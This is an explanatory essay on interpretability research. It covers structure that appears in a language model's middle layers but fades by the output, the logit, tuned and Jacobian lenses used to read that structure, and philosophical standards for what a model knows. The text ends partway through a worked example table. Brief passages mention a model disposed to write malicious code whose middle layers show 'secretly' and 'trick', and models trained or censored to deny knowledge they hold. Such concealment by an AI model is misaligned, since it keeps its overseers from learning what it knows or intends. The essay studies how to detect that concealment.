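# Transient structure in the middle layers of language models and what it shows about what they know

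## Layers, the residual stream and the question

Transient structure is structure that researchers can read from a language model's middle layers but much less well, or not at all, from its last ones. It might be the intermediate result of a sum, or a signal that separates true statements from false ones. Because the model's output comes from the last layers, such a finding leaves it unclear whether the model knows the information or only computed it as a step toward something else. Deciding between these requires a rough understanding of how the model works.

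### From text to a prediction

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens can be words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and models differ in how they divide text into them. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. To write, a model picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs again.

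The usual design, the transformer, is a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). At every token position it keeps one vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in the largest. The vector begins as a stored entry for the token itself, and each layer adds something to it:

$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + F_l(h^{(l)})$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the vector after $l$ layers and $F_l$ is whatever the next layer computes, from this vector and from the vectors at earlier positions. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Writing the equation out for all $L$ layers gives

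$$h^{(L)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} F_l(h^{(l)})$$

so the final vector is the original token plus everything that any layer added. No layer replaces the vector outright. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, draw the consequence: information stays in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it, by writing its negative. They saw hints that some components do this, and a plausible reason for it, which is crowding. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons below that point outnumber the dimensions of the vector by about a hundred to one. Still, deletion is only one way for a concept to become unreadable. "Overwriting", the common word for the late change in which content about the context gives way to content about the next token, leaves open whether anything is lost.

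Each layer has two parts. A feed-forward network works on every position separately. Attention moves information between positions, and it does so through three vectors that it computes at each one: a query, a key and a value. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the standard form, which for a single attention head comes to

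$$q_i = W_Q h_i, \qquad k_j = W_K h_j, \qquad v_j = W_V h_j$$

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{out}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Position $i$ compares its query with the key of each position up to and including itself. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head adds the values, mixed in those proportions, to the stream at $i$. Later positions are out of bounds: a token can draw on what came before it and never on what follows.

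The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the model stores them, for every layer and position, in the key-value cache. The cache holds no information that was not already in the residual stream. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran six models without the cache, recomputed the keys and values from the stream, and got the same output token for token. (In layers that attend only to a sliding window of recent text, rebuilding a key also requires the token's place in the window.) The cache matters for transient structure because it stores keys and values from every layer. Those that a later token reads at layer 20 come from the earlier tokens' vectors at that layer, not from their final vectors. A concept that has faded by the last layer at one position can therefore still reach every position after it.

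At the top of the stack sits the unembedding, a fixed matrix $W_U$ that turns the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the prediction is

$$p(x_{i+1} \mid x_{\le i}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, h_i^{(L)})$$

and the model makes one at every position, not only at the end of the text. Training adjusts the weights, meaning all the matrices above and their like, so as to reduce the next-token loss over texts of length $T$:

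$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{t=2}^{T} \log \frac{1}{p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})}$$

The loss is large wherever the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, point out that under this loss, each vector inside the stack has two functions. It contributes to the prediction at its own position and supplies keys and values to later positions. The vector that leaves the last layer is used only for the prediction, because no further layer reads it.

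### A concept in the middle, another word at the end

Researchers use two kinds of tool to read a model's layers. The first is a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true, from the vectors at one layer. If the probe predicts well on new examples, that kind of probe can decode the property at that layer.

A lens is a fixed map from a middle-layer vector to scores over the vocabulary, which lets a person read the vector as a ranked list of words. The simplest one, the logit lens, skips the remaining layers and applies the unembedding directly to the vector.

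Even on plain text, a lens shows the vector changing from a representation of the current token into a prediction of the next one as it moves through the layers. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) tracked this change in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers. On a passage about the Fourier transform, layers 0 to 6 mostly gave the input word, and layers 21 to 26 mostly gave the next word or something close to it. The layers in between gave many unrelated tokens, such as "lenker" and "AddTagHelper". Over 1,000 Wikipedia sequences, the shift from the current token to the next happened at around layer 17.

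The model often settles on its final word even later. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) defines a token's settling layer as the earliest layer from which the lens's top word remains the model's final word. In five of six models, more than half of all tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. The share ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B. The top word at a middle layer therefore often differs from the output, and this difference alone is not evidence of a suppressed thought.

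Suppose a model with 40 layers, which treats every word as one token, processes the text "My uncle says spiders are insects, so the spider in this jar is an". At the position of "an", a lens ranks "arachnid" first at layer 24. By layer 40 it ranks "insect" first, and the model outputs that word. Does the model know that a spider is an arachnid?

Something much like this happens in real models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", a lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers. In the final layers, the top-ranked token became "edly", the rest of the word. This case is fairly easy to interpret, because the instructions told the model to think about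 one thing while writing another, and without such an instruction the target concepts almost never appeared. In the spider case, the two words compete for the same place in the sentence, and at least three interpretations are possible.

Perhaps the model knows that the spider is an arachnid, but its output fails to show it. On this reading, the uncle's premise leads the last layers to "insect" even though the fact was available all along. This reading matters most in practice. The citrus experimenters also applied their lens to a model disposed to write malicious code and found the words "secretly" and "trick". If the middle layers contain things like that and the output does not, then reading the output is a poor way to find out what a model knows or is trying to do.

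On a more deflationary reading, "arachnid" is only a working step. Long division produces remainders that nobody would report as the answer, and a network looking for a category word may pass through neighbouring categories in the same way. The clearest examples come from arithmetic. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) reports that the result of the intermediate calculation was the top logit-lens token in 2,799 of 4,401 prompts, or 63.6%. A model that computes 6 on the way to 10 does not believe that the answer is 6. "Arachnid" might not even be a step, since a vector can carry leftover information from earlier processing that no later computation uses, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. Distinguishing a step from a leftover requires an intervention, which means changing the vector mid-run and checking whether the output changes.

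The instrument may also have produced the finding. The sentence contains the word "spider", and a lens that maps traces of "spider" onto nearby vocabulary would rank "arachnid" highly whether or not the model had classified anything. Probes have a similar problem. *Excess Separability* (2026) reviews the arguments that a probe's accuracy mixes what the vector encodes with what the probe learned, and that a powerful enough probe will recover any property computable from the input text. The usual safeguard, which *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also covers, is a control task. The researcher trains the same probe on random labels and counts only accuracy above that baseline as evidence about the representation.

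Probes and lenses can also mislead about when a structure disappears. A linear probe that finds nothing at layer 40 shows only that the property is not linearly decodable there, and nonlinear probes have recovered sentence structure more accurately than linear ones. "Arachnid" could persist to the last layer in a form the lens does not detect, in which case the structure was recoded rather than transient.

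These readings can overlap. A fact the model knows may also serve as a working step, and most facts that are useful to it presumably do. It makes sense to address the artefact reading early, because if it is correct, there is nothing for the other two to explain.

### Transient over depth, over a text, over training

"Arachnid" appears and disappears across the layers of a single forward pass, at one token position. Researchers also use the word "transient", or the same idea, for two other kinds of change.

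One is change over the course of a text. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions, and included prompts declaring an "opposite day" in the training set, so that the probe would not simply track whichever answer the model was about to give. Then they replayed conversations to the model, among them one about its own consciousness. Their score for a set of questions $q_i$ is

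$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score and $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ are the factual and non-factual answers. For general science questions the margin held roughly steady. For questions on the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", it turned negative: the probe now scored the non-factual answers as the factual ones. This happened even when another model had written the script, though a science-fiction story presented as a story had a much weaker effect.

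The flip appeared as soon as factuality became decodable, about a third of the way through the layers, and stayed fairly constant through the final layer. A representation can therefore be unstable over a conversation but stable across layers, so evidence of one kind of transience is not evidence of the other.

The remaining kind is change over training. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to infer a hidden linear rule from example pairs. When the training data contained an intermediate number of distinct rules, the networks first approached ridge regression, a general method that copes with unseen rules, then drifted towards a solution specialised to the rules in the training set. The general way of computing disappears over thousands of updates to the weights. The paper's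 title calls this "transient structure", so a search for the term turns up both literatures.

### What "stable" can mean

The fact that "arachnid" was transient doesn't settle whether it counts as knowledge, because a neural network keeps information in two places. *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (Ba, Hinton and colleagues, 2016) gives the classic division between activities, which represent the current or recent input, and weights, which capture regularities across many inputs. In an ordinary language model, the weights stay fixed after training, while the activations, including the residual stream, exist only for the text being processed. The key-value cache lasts longer than a single pass, but *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still classes it as a transient computational state.

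Information can be in one of these places and missing from the other. In *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning*, Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave four small models 50 examples built around made-up words, either in the context or through brief further training. The models recalled the facts perfectly when the examples were in context, but recall never passed 5% when the examples were only in the weights. One model that they trained ten times longer still reached only 4.67%. Brief training on 50 examples is very different from the original training run, so the result does not mean that weights are bad at holding facts. It does mean that anyone who finds a structure in the activations should ask whether it came from the context or the weights. In the spider sentence, "insect" appears in the text but "arachnid" does not, so if the reading is genuine,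 the connection must come from the weights.

Activations at every layer last only until the run ends. Fading by layer 40 therefore does not, on its own, rule out "arachnid" as knowledge. The model's disposition to form the structure again can still be stable. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly describes knowledge as facts or relations that can be "stably reproduced and verified". One way to test this in the spider example is to vary the sentence by replacing the uncle with another speaker, changing the language, or asking about legs instead of mentioning a jar. If "arachnid" returns in the middle layers whenever the spider's class is relevant to the text, the model has a lasting disposition, even though each instance is brief. Reliable return is a weaker test than it sounds, though, because a lens that wrongly outputs "arachnid" for "spider" will do so in every sentence about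 spiders.

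## What it could mean for a model to know something

Philosophers call an attitude occurrent while it is active and dispositional when it is inactive but ready for use (Chalmers, 2025, *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*). A sleeping person, for example, still has the dispositional belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, the activations would hold the occurrent attitudes, so whatever a lens finds at layer 24 is at most an occurrent attitude.

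It is also some way short of a belief, because "arachnid" is only a concept. A belief needs a proposition, such as "this spider is an arachnid", and a particular attitude to it, since a system can also suppose a proposition or have it as a goal. In an example from Chalmers, the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, but the system could be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". In the uncle's sentence, "arachnid" could be the model's own classification of the spider or a correction the model predicts someone in the story will make.

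Some philosophers think the enquiry is misplaced. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that models learn only to predict tokens, so any beliefs they had would be about statistical correlations between tokens. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) had already objected that this kind of argument confuses what training optimises for with how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helps them reproduce. This shows only that models might track the truth, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models might not.

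Knowledge requires more than belief, but philosophers disagree about what else it requires. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) turn five definitions of knowledge into conditions on a language model. The first requires a true belief that fits with everything that follows from it. Three others require, respectively, that the belief is justified, that the model reached it by aiming at the truth, and that it leads to correct predictions on relevant matters. The last treats knowledge as basic and describes it as a store of known propositions, which nobody had identified inside a language model. They also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists. Most of the philosophers (62%) and computer scientists (57%) agreed with the truth-aiming definition, which is among the hardest to test. Among the philosophers, 54% said current models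 know nothing and 11% said they know something, compared with 31% and 34% of the computer scientists.

Researchers who study a model's layers mostly work with rougher standards, and their choice largely decides what they conclude about "arachnid".

### What the model reliably says

A common test of whether a model knows a fact is to have it fill in a blank. If it completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin", the test counts it as knowing the capital of Germany. But Fierro and colleagues note that the same model may produce "Hamburg" when the wording changes, so the answer has to stay the same across paraphrases to count as knowledge.

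By this standard, structure that never reaches the output is not knowledge. But a single sentence isn't enough to show what a model reliably says. If the spider model answers "arachnid" whenever someone asks directly what kind of animal a spider is, then it knows the fact. "Insect" might then be a one-off error, or a sensible guess at how a person with this uncle would continue.

People attribute beliefs to one another largely to predict behaviour, and a language model's behaviour is its output. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether attributing beliefs to models is useful in the same way. They inferred a single hidden number from a model's outputs, which they interpreted as its degree of belief, and found that for highly capable models this number helped predict responses to new prompts. This is good evidence that belief is a useful concept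 even without looking inside the model.

Developers can train a model not to say something it knows. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained to give answers that consistently fit a user of one gender while denying that it knows the user's gender. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies the same problem in real censored models, which withhold or deny facts they know. An instruction in the prompt can have a similar effect.

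A defender could widen the standard to include what the model does as well as what it says. The gender model's advice, for instance, reveals its secret. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) compares a model's stated beliefs with its decisions, and elicits them in separate contexts so that the stated beliefs can't influence the decisions. The wider standard covers secrets that affect behaviour, but it doesn't help with a model that gives the same answer to every question.

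### What a reader can decode from some layer

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a model of that kind. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, 1,200 logical conclusions and asked whether each followed from its premises. Half did, and half contained a single error. The model answered "YES" every time. Yet a linear probe on layer 18, tested on proof structures that it had not seen in training, reached an AUC of 0.96. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is chance.)

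They define a model as knowing a property at a layer to the degree that a linear reader can predict the property from that layer's vectors, and as expressing it to the degree that the model's answer predicts it. By these definitions, the small model knew which conclusions were valid but did not express it, because it scored "YES" above "NO" for every conclusion. The information about validity was not transient, though. It was still present in the final scores, where the lead of "YES" over "NO" tended to be larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.89.

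Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives decodability a more formal basis. She proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and it could in principle misrepresent the property. Probes test the first. If $Z$ is the property and $h$ the vector, then

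$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \;\ge\; H(Z) - \text{the probe's expected loss}$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property and $H(Z \mid h)$ is what remains of it for someone who has seen the vector. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss can't be lower than that remainder, so a good probe guarantees a minimum of information. Nothing here favours the last layer. Harding even suggests that the middle layers are the natural place for claims about representation, because simple probes often succeed only there.

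This standard handles silent models well, but with a powerful enough probe it credits a model with every property computable from the text, because the vectors preserve the text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) studies the map from prompts to hidden states. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains the consequence for the last layer, which is that no two texts produce the same set of final vectors under conditions that GPT-2 meets. A powerful enough probe could therefore reconstruct the uncle's sentence from layer 40 and classify the spider as an arachnid, even if the model had never classified anything. Such a probe could recover every computable property of the text at any layer, so structure is transient only relative to a probe with limited power.

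Researchers therefore restrict the reader, usually to linear probes, and run control tasks. These measures help a good deal, but they don't show that the model knows the information it carries. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) uses the old example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age even though the tree doesn't represent its age.

Treating knowledge as information also fails to explain error. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of a person wearing prism glasses who reaches left for an object on the right. The person's internal state depends on the visual stimulus just as much as anyone else's, so the amount of information can't explain why the reach was wrong. The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* applies this objection to language models, arguing that a model that predicts the next tokens well isn't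 misrepresenting anything by its own standard.

### What the model's later computation uses

If the rest of the model relies on "arachnid", then it is more than a tree ring. To test for this, Harding describes an ideal intervention $a$, which changes the vector $h$ so as to remove information about one property and leave everything else alone:

$$H(g_Z(a(h))) > H(g_Z(h)) \quad \text{for every plausible probe } g_Z \text{ of the property } Z$$

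$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(g_Y(h)\,\|\,g_Y(a(h))\big) \approx 0 \quad \text{for every plausible probe } g_Y \text{ of any other property } Y$$

The first line requires the intervention to make the probes less certain about $Z$. The second requires it to leave their predictions about other properties nearly unchanged ($D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are). The model uses the information if its output then gets worse in the way that losing $Z$ should cause. For example, a model continuing "the man with the children" might give "is" 99% and "are" 1%. If the intervention removes whether the subject is singular or plural, the two should move towards 50% each. A jump from "is" to "was" would also make the prediction worse, but it would not be evidence that the model uses the subject's number.

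Real experiments only approximate this. Nobody can train every plausible probe or control for every other property, and Harding treats the support for a claim as a matter of degree. She also warns that backup mechanisms can cancel the effect of a change in an early layer before it reaches the output. An intervention that leaves the output unchanged is therefore weaker evidence than one that works.

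Harding's third criterion, which concerns misrepresentation, can also be tested. Suppose a model judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that one of its vectors marks "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes that vector to mark a noun and leaves the rest alone. If the model now finds the sentence more acceptable, the vector was misrepresenting the word. *Representation in large language models* (2025) shares much of Harding's account but rejects this criterion, arguing that misrepresentation on its own explains nothing. It also objects to defining representation relative to a task. The test is worth running either way, because researchers can use it to distinguish wrong content from missing content.

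The use standard suits transient structure better than the previous two. A layer just above 24 could read "arachnid" and use it, after which it would not need to stay readable until layer 40. Later tokens could also read it through the key-value cache. Evidence of use can also strengthen a probing result that would be ambiguous alone. Chalmers cites a network trained on the board game Othello. Probes could decode which squares held black or white pieces, and when researchers changed a black piece to a white one in the activations, the network's moves suited the altered board.

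Tests of use also need a reader, because the researcher has to decide which part of the vector stands for the property. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) found that when this choice could be made with flexible non-linear maps, interventions had the predicted effect more than 80% of the time even in randomly initialised models, which had learned nothing. In randomly initialised Pythia language models, near-perfect maps existed for a task about who receives an object in a sentence. Restricting the maps to linear ones removes the problem but may miss content that the model stores non-linearly.

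Even a well-run test doesn't settle what attitude a model takes toward what it represents. A model that computes 6 on the way to 10 uses the 6, and it may well know that the bracketed expression equals 6 without believing that 6 is the answer. The intervention shows that the number affects the model's answer, but the researcher still has to work out which proposition the number belongs to. The same problem arises with suppositions, since a system can reason from a proposition without accepting it.

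### What the model could report or apply

A person who knows that spiders are arachnids can state the fact and also use it to sort specimens or correct someone's mistake. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* looks for something similar in models. It uses the idea of access consciousness, meaning that information is available for speech, reasoning and the control of action, and makes no claim about subjective experience. According to Anthropic's summary, once "France" is active in the right set of representations, Claude can recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

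This standard is attractive because a state that feeds only one fixed operation looks more like a reflex than like knowledge. It also means that late fading matters fairly little. If "arachnid" was available to many operations while it lasted, it still meets the standard even though it is absent at layer 40.

The condition "if asked" creates a problem, though, because a question adds tokens to the text and the model computes its answer afresh as it processes them. A correct answer from the spider model shows that it can produce the fact, but not that the vector at "an" contained it, since the fact may have come straight from the weights. A better test is to change the vector first and then ask several different questions. If the altered class turns up in the answers, those answers depended on the vector.

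Content that the model uses but can't report is a harder problem. Anthropic found that when it blocked the reportable representations, Claude lost its higher-order functions but still spoke fluently, used correct grammar and recalled simple facts. The recall of simple facts is awkward for a standard of knowledge, because most people would name such facts first as things a model knows. Hugging Face's *J-Space* discusses a case from the same research in which the model seems to use the fact that a text is in Spanish by two routes. One supports ordinary language processing, and the other makes "Spanish" available for report and flexible reasoning. The intervention disrupted only the second route. It is unclear whether the model still knows that the text is Spanish, since its later computation uses the fact but the model can't report it.

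The gender model from earlier is similar, since it applies knowledge that it denies having. "Report or apply" therefore has to mean that either one is enough, because requiring both would miss knowledge that training has suppressed.

### What meets the conditions for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein set the highest bar. They require four things of a representation before it counts as belief-like, all of them matters of degree:

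- Accuracy: what the representation marks as true should mostly be true, on questions where the model ought to get the answer right.
- Coherence: it should be roughly consistent, give the same result for paraphrases, and extend to sentences built with "and" or "not".
- Uniformity: one way of decoding it should work across topics.
- Use: the model should rely on it, as a belief, in deciding what to output.

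All four are required because other things can pass for belief on one or two of them. Earlier researchers had trained probes on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and found high accuracy. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though the probes had trained on other negated sentences, so the probes had not been detecting truth. Coherence alone is not enough either, because "most Westerners believe this" is about as consistent a label as "this is true". *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites the four conditions as a reason not to base a belief claim on a single verbal report, and notes evidence that the probabilities that models report violate the basic axioms of probability.

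None of the conditions requires a belief to last until the final layer. Herrmann and Levinstein also point to a finding that truth probes work better at later layers as sentences become logically more complex. The model might first evaluate the parts of "A and B" and then combine them. A method that picks the right layer for each kind of sentence could still count as uniform. A probe fixed at one layer might then show a decline when the belief has only moved to another layer.

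Requiring strict coherence excludes too much. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct about the platypus. It answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, that mammals don't lay eggs, and that platypuses do. Under their definition requiring full coherence, the model does not know that platypuses are mammals, because its other answers contradict it. Many people would fail in the same way. Under the definition based on useful predictions, the model still counts as knowing it, since "mammals don't lay eggs" is right nearly all the time. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) also supports a graded approach. It found that models' probabilities were rarely exactly coherent but usually needed only modest adjustments to become so.

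Uniformity is the most doubtful of the four requirements. A model could track the truth about cities in one direction of its vectors and the truth about plants in another, and be right about both. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that such a model would have beliefs in some sense. They require uniformity because it makes a representation useful to the people studying it, and they cite evidence that the direction for truth differs between positive and negative statements about cities. Uniformity seems reasonable as a requirement for a measuring instrument, but it is hard to defend as a condition on what a model can believe.

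Coherence and uniformity apply more naturally to a truth signal, which assigns a value to any sentence, than to a single intermediate answer like "arachnid". An intermediate answer can meet these conditions only as part of a larger system. For such answers, the sensible minimum is to show that the model uses them, provided that the researcher restricts the reader and says how. Claiming that the model believes the answer requires more evidence.

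| The model knows… | Kind of test | If the structure is gone at the output |
|---|---|---|
| what it reliably says | Ask in many wordings; compare the answers with the model's decisions | It doesn't count, unless the same content appears in other outputs |
| what a reader can decode from any layer | Train restricted probes on each layer, with control tasks | It counts at every layer where the probe succeeds |
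| what its later computation uses | Change the property in the vector, hold other properties fixed, and look for the expected change in output | It counts if later layers or later tokens used it first |
| what it could report or apply | Change the vector, then ask several different questions that depend on it | It counts if it was available to many operations while it lasted |
| what it believes | Check accuracy (with negations), coherence and transfer to new topics, then intervene to test use | It can count, and the belief may have moved to another layer |

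## Reading a layer in words: the logit lens, tuned lens and Jacobian lens

Someone has to notice "arachnid" at layer 24 before anyone can test whether the model knows it. A probe is little help here because it finds only the property it was trained to find. A lens scores the whole vocabulary, so a word nobody was looking for can score highest. Researchers mostly use three lenses: the logit lens (2020), the tuned lens (2023) and the Jacobian lens (July 2026). They differ in what they substitute for the layers they skip, and they can give different words for the same vector.

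### The logit lens

The logit lens puts nothing there. A blogger who signs as nostalgebraist described it in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*. It applies the model's own output step, including the rescaling, to the vector at layer $l$:

$$\text{logit lens}(h^{(l)}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{(l)})\big)$$

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the logit lens as setting the later layers' additions to zero, so the lens gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at layer $l$.

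In a 48-layer version of GPT-2, these early predictions often made sense. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", one layer gave "oreceptor" and a later one gave the correct "oregressive". By the middle layers, the model's final choice usually ranked near the top. One exception was a text that contained "when people say plasma" twice. At the second "say", "plasma" ranked far down until the last layers, where it came first. The model had evidently stored enough information somewhere to copy the word, but not in a form that the lens decoded as "plasma".

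It is a little surprising that the logit lens works. As *interpreting GPT* points out, a network could compute exactly the same function as GPT-2 while each layer first rotated the vector in some arbitrary way. No information would be lost, but the unembedding would turn the middle vectors into nonsense. Such rotations are less likely in transformers because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, and because training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

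But these pressures don't keep the coordinates fixed. Belrose and colleagues found that in Pythia 12B, the way the vectors vary across their dimensions changes gradually with depth. In many models, it also changes sharply at the final layer. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top word was often just the input token in more than half of the layers.

The logit lens is also biased towards particular words. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average probabilities over a large amount of text differed from the average of the model's real predictions by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of a small Pythia model and one roughly 75 times its size differed by 0.0068 bits. Some words therefore score too high in the middle layers whatever the text is about. If "arachnid" were one of them, it would rank highly even in a text about tax law, so it helps to run the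 lens on unrelated text before interpreting a single word.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct both the drift and the bias. It inserts an affine map, which is a matrix $A_l$ plus a constant vector $b_l$, between the layer and the unembedding:

$$\text{tuned lens}_l(h^{(l)}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_l h^{(l)} + b_l)\big)$$

They train a separate map for each layer, on ordinary text, to match the model's own final prediction $p$ as closely as possible:

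$$\min_{A_l,\,b_l}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\|\, \text{tuned lens}_l(h^{(l)})\big)\Big]$$

The matrix can undo a rotation, and the constant makes up for whatever the later layers add on average. Training the lens to match the model's prediction, rather than the word that really came next, avoids rewarding it for learning things about language that the model itself has not learned. The tuned lens worked much better than the logit lens across models of up to 20 billion parameters, including some on which the logit lens had failed. Its readings also have some connection to the model's output, which tended to change disproportionately when the experimenters removed the directions that most affected the lens.

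This training target is a drawback for studying transient structure, though, because the lens learns to use anything in the vector that helps predict the final word, including clues the model has not yet used. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls this skipping ahead. In one of its test prompts, the model had to identify Mars to reach the answer "red". The other two lenses ranked "Mars" first in layers before "red" appeared at the top. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way up the model, and ranked "Mars" lower, if at all. Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the tuned lens recovered fewer of those concepts than either of the other lenses, and almost none in two of the sets.

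In the same comparison, the tuned lens's matrix did almost nothing in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. The tuned lens's whole advantage over the logit lens there came from the constant, so its output was mostly a good prediction about text in general that didn't depend on the vector.

In the uncle's sentence, a tuned lens could well give "insect" at layer 24 while another lens gives "arachnid". A researcher who used only the tuned lens would conclude that the model never formed "arachnid". If an intermediate doesn't appear in the tuned lens's output, that is weak evidence that the model didn't form it.

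### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, replaces the skipped layers with an estimate of their average effect. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here its entries give the change in each number of the final vector for a small change in each number of the middle vector. The lens averages these matrices and then proceeds like the logit lens:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\;t,\;t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h^{(L)}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(l)}_{t}}\right], \qquad \text{J-lens}(h^{(l)}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l\,h^{(l)})\big)$$

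The average covers prompts, source positions $t$ and target positions $t' \ge t$. A middle vector can affect later positions through attention, so the lens includes effects on words the model has not yet written. Its top words are those the vector would push the model towards saying, now or later, on average over many contexts.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, report that fitting the lens takes one forward pass and $d$ backward passes per prompt, where $d$ is the number of entries in the vector. They also note that the reference code differs slightly from the published formula. It sums over later positions instead of averaging, and it skips the first 16 tokens of each prompt, whose statistics are unusual. Anthropic used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, though as few as ten sequences were enough to beat the other two lenses at finding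 intermediates. After fitting, each reading takes one matrix multiplication.

The J-lens becomes the logit lens when $J_l$ is the identity matrix. Unlike the tuned lens, the J-lens has no constant term and isn't trained to match the model's output. It predicts the next word less accurately than the tuned lens at every depth, and less accurately than even the logit lens through most of the network. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* regards this as a feature, since the lens is meant to expose the computation that leads to the output. That seems right for finding intermediates, but the weaker prediction also makes a J-lens reading a poor guide to what the model would have output had it stopped early.

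A concept can appear many layers earlier with one lens than with another. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) gave the 34-layer model Gemma-3-4B-it questions such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the city's name, the state entered the top five words of the J-lens at layer 7 and of the logit lens at layer 22 (medians over 25 questions). A wrong state never entered the top five of either lens, so the early J-lens reading does not just reflect a general preference for state names.

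### A rotated concept, worked through

The lenses give the most clearly different results when a layer stores a concept along a different direction from the one the unembedding uses for the word. In a simplified example, the residual stream has two numbers, the vocabulary has two words, and there is no rescaling step. The unembedding takes the first number as the score for "arachnid" and the second as the score for "insect", so "arachnid" points along $(1, 0)$ in these output coordinates.

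At layer 24, however, this model stores "arachnid" along $(0, 1)$, and for the spider its vector is $(0, 2)$. The layers from there to layer 40 do two things. They turn the vector clockwise by a quarter turn, and they add 3 to the score for "insect", because the uncle's premise favours that word:

$$h^{(40)} = R\,h^{(24)} + c, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad c = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

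The turn takes $(0, 2)$ to $(2, 0)$, and the addition makes it $(2, 3)$. The model outputs "insect" with probability $e^3/(e^2 + e^3)$, or 73%.

| Reading | What it does to the vector | Scores for "arachnid" and "insect" | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, layer 24 | Nothing | 0 and 2 | "insect", 88% |
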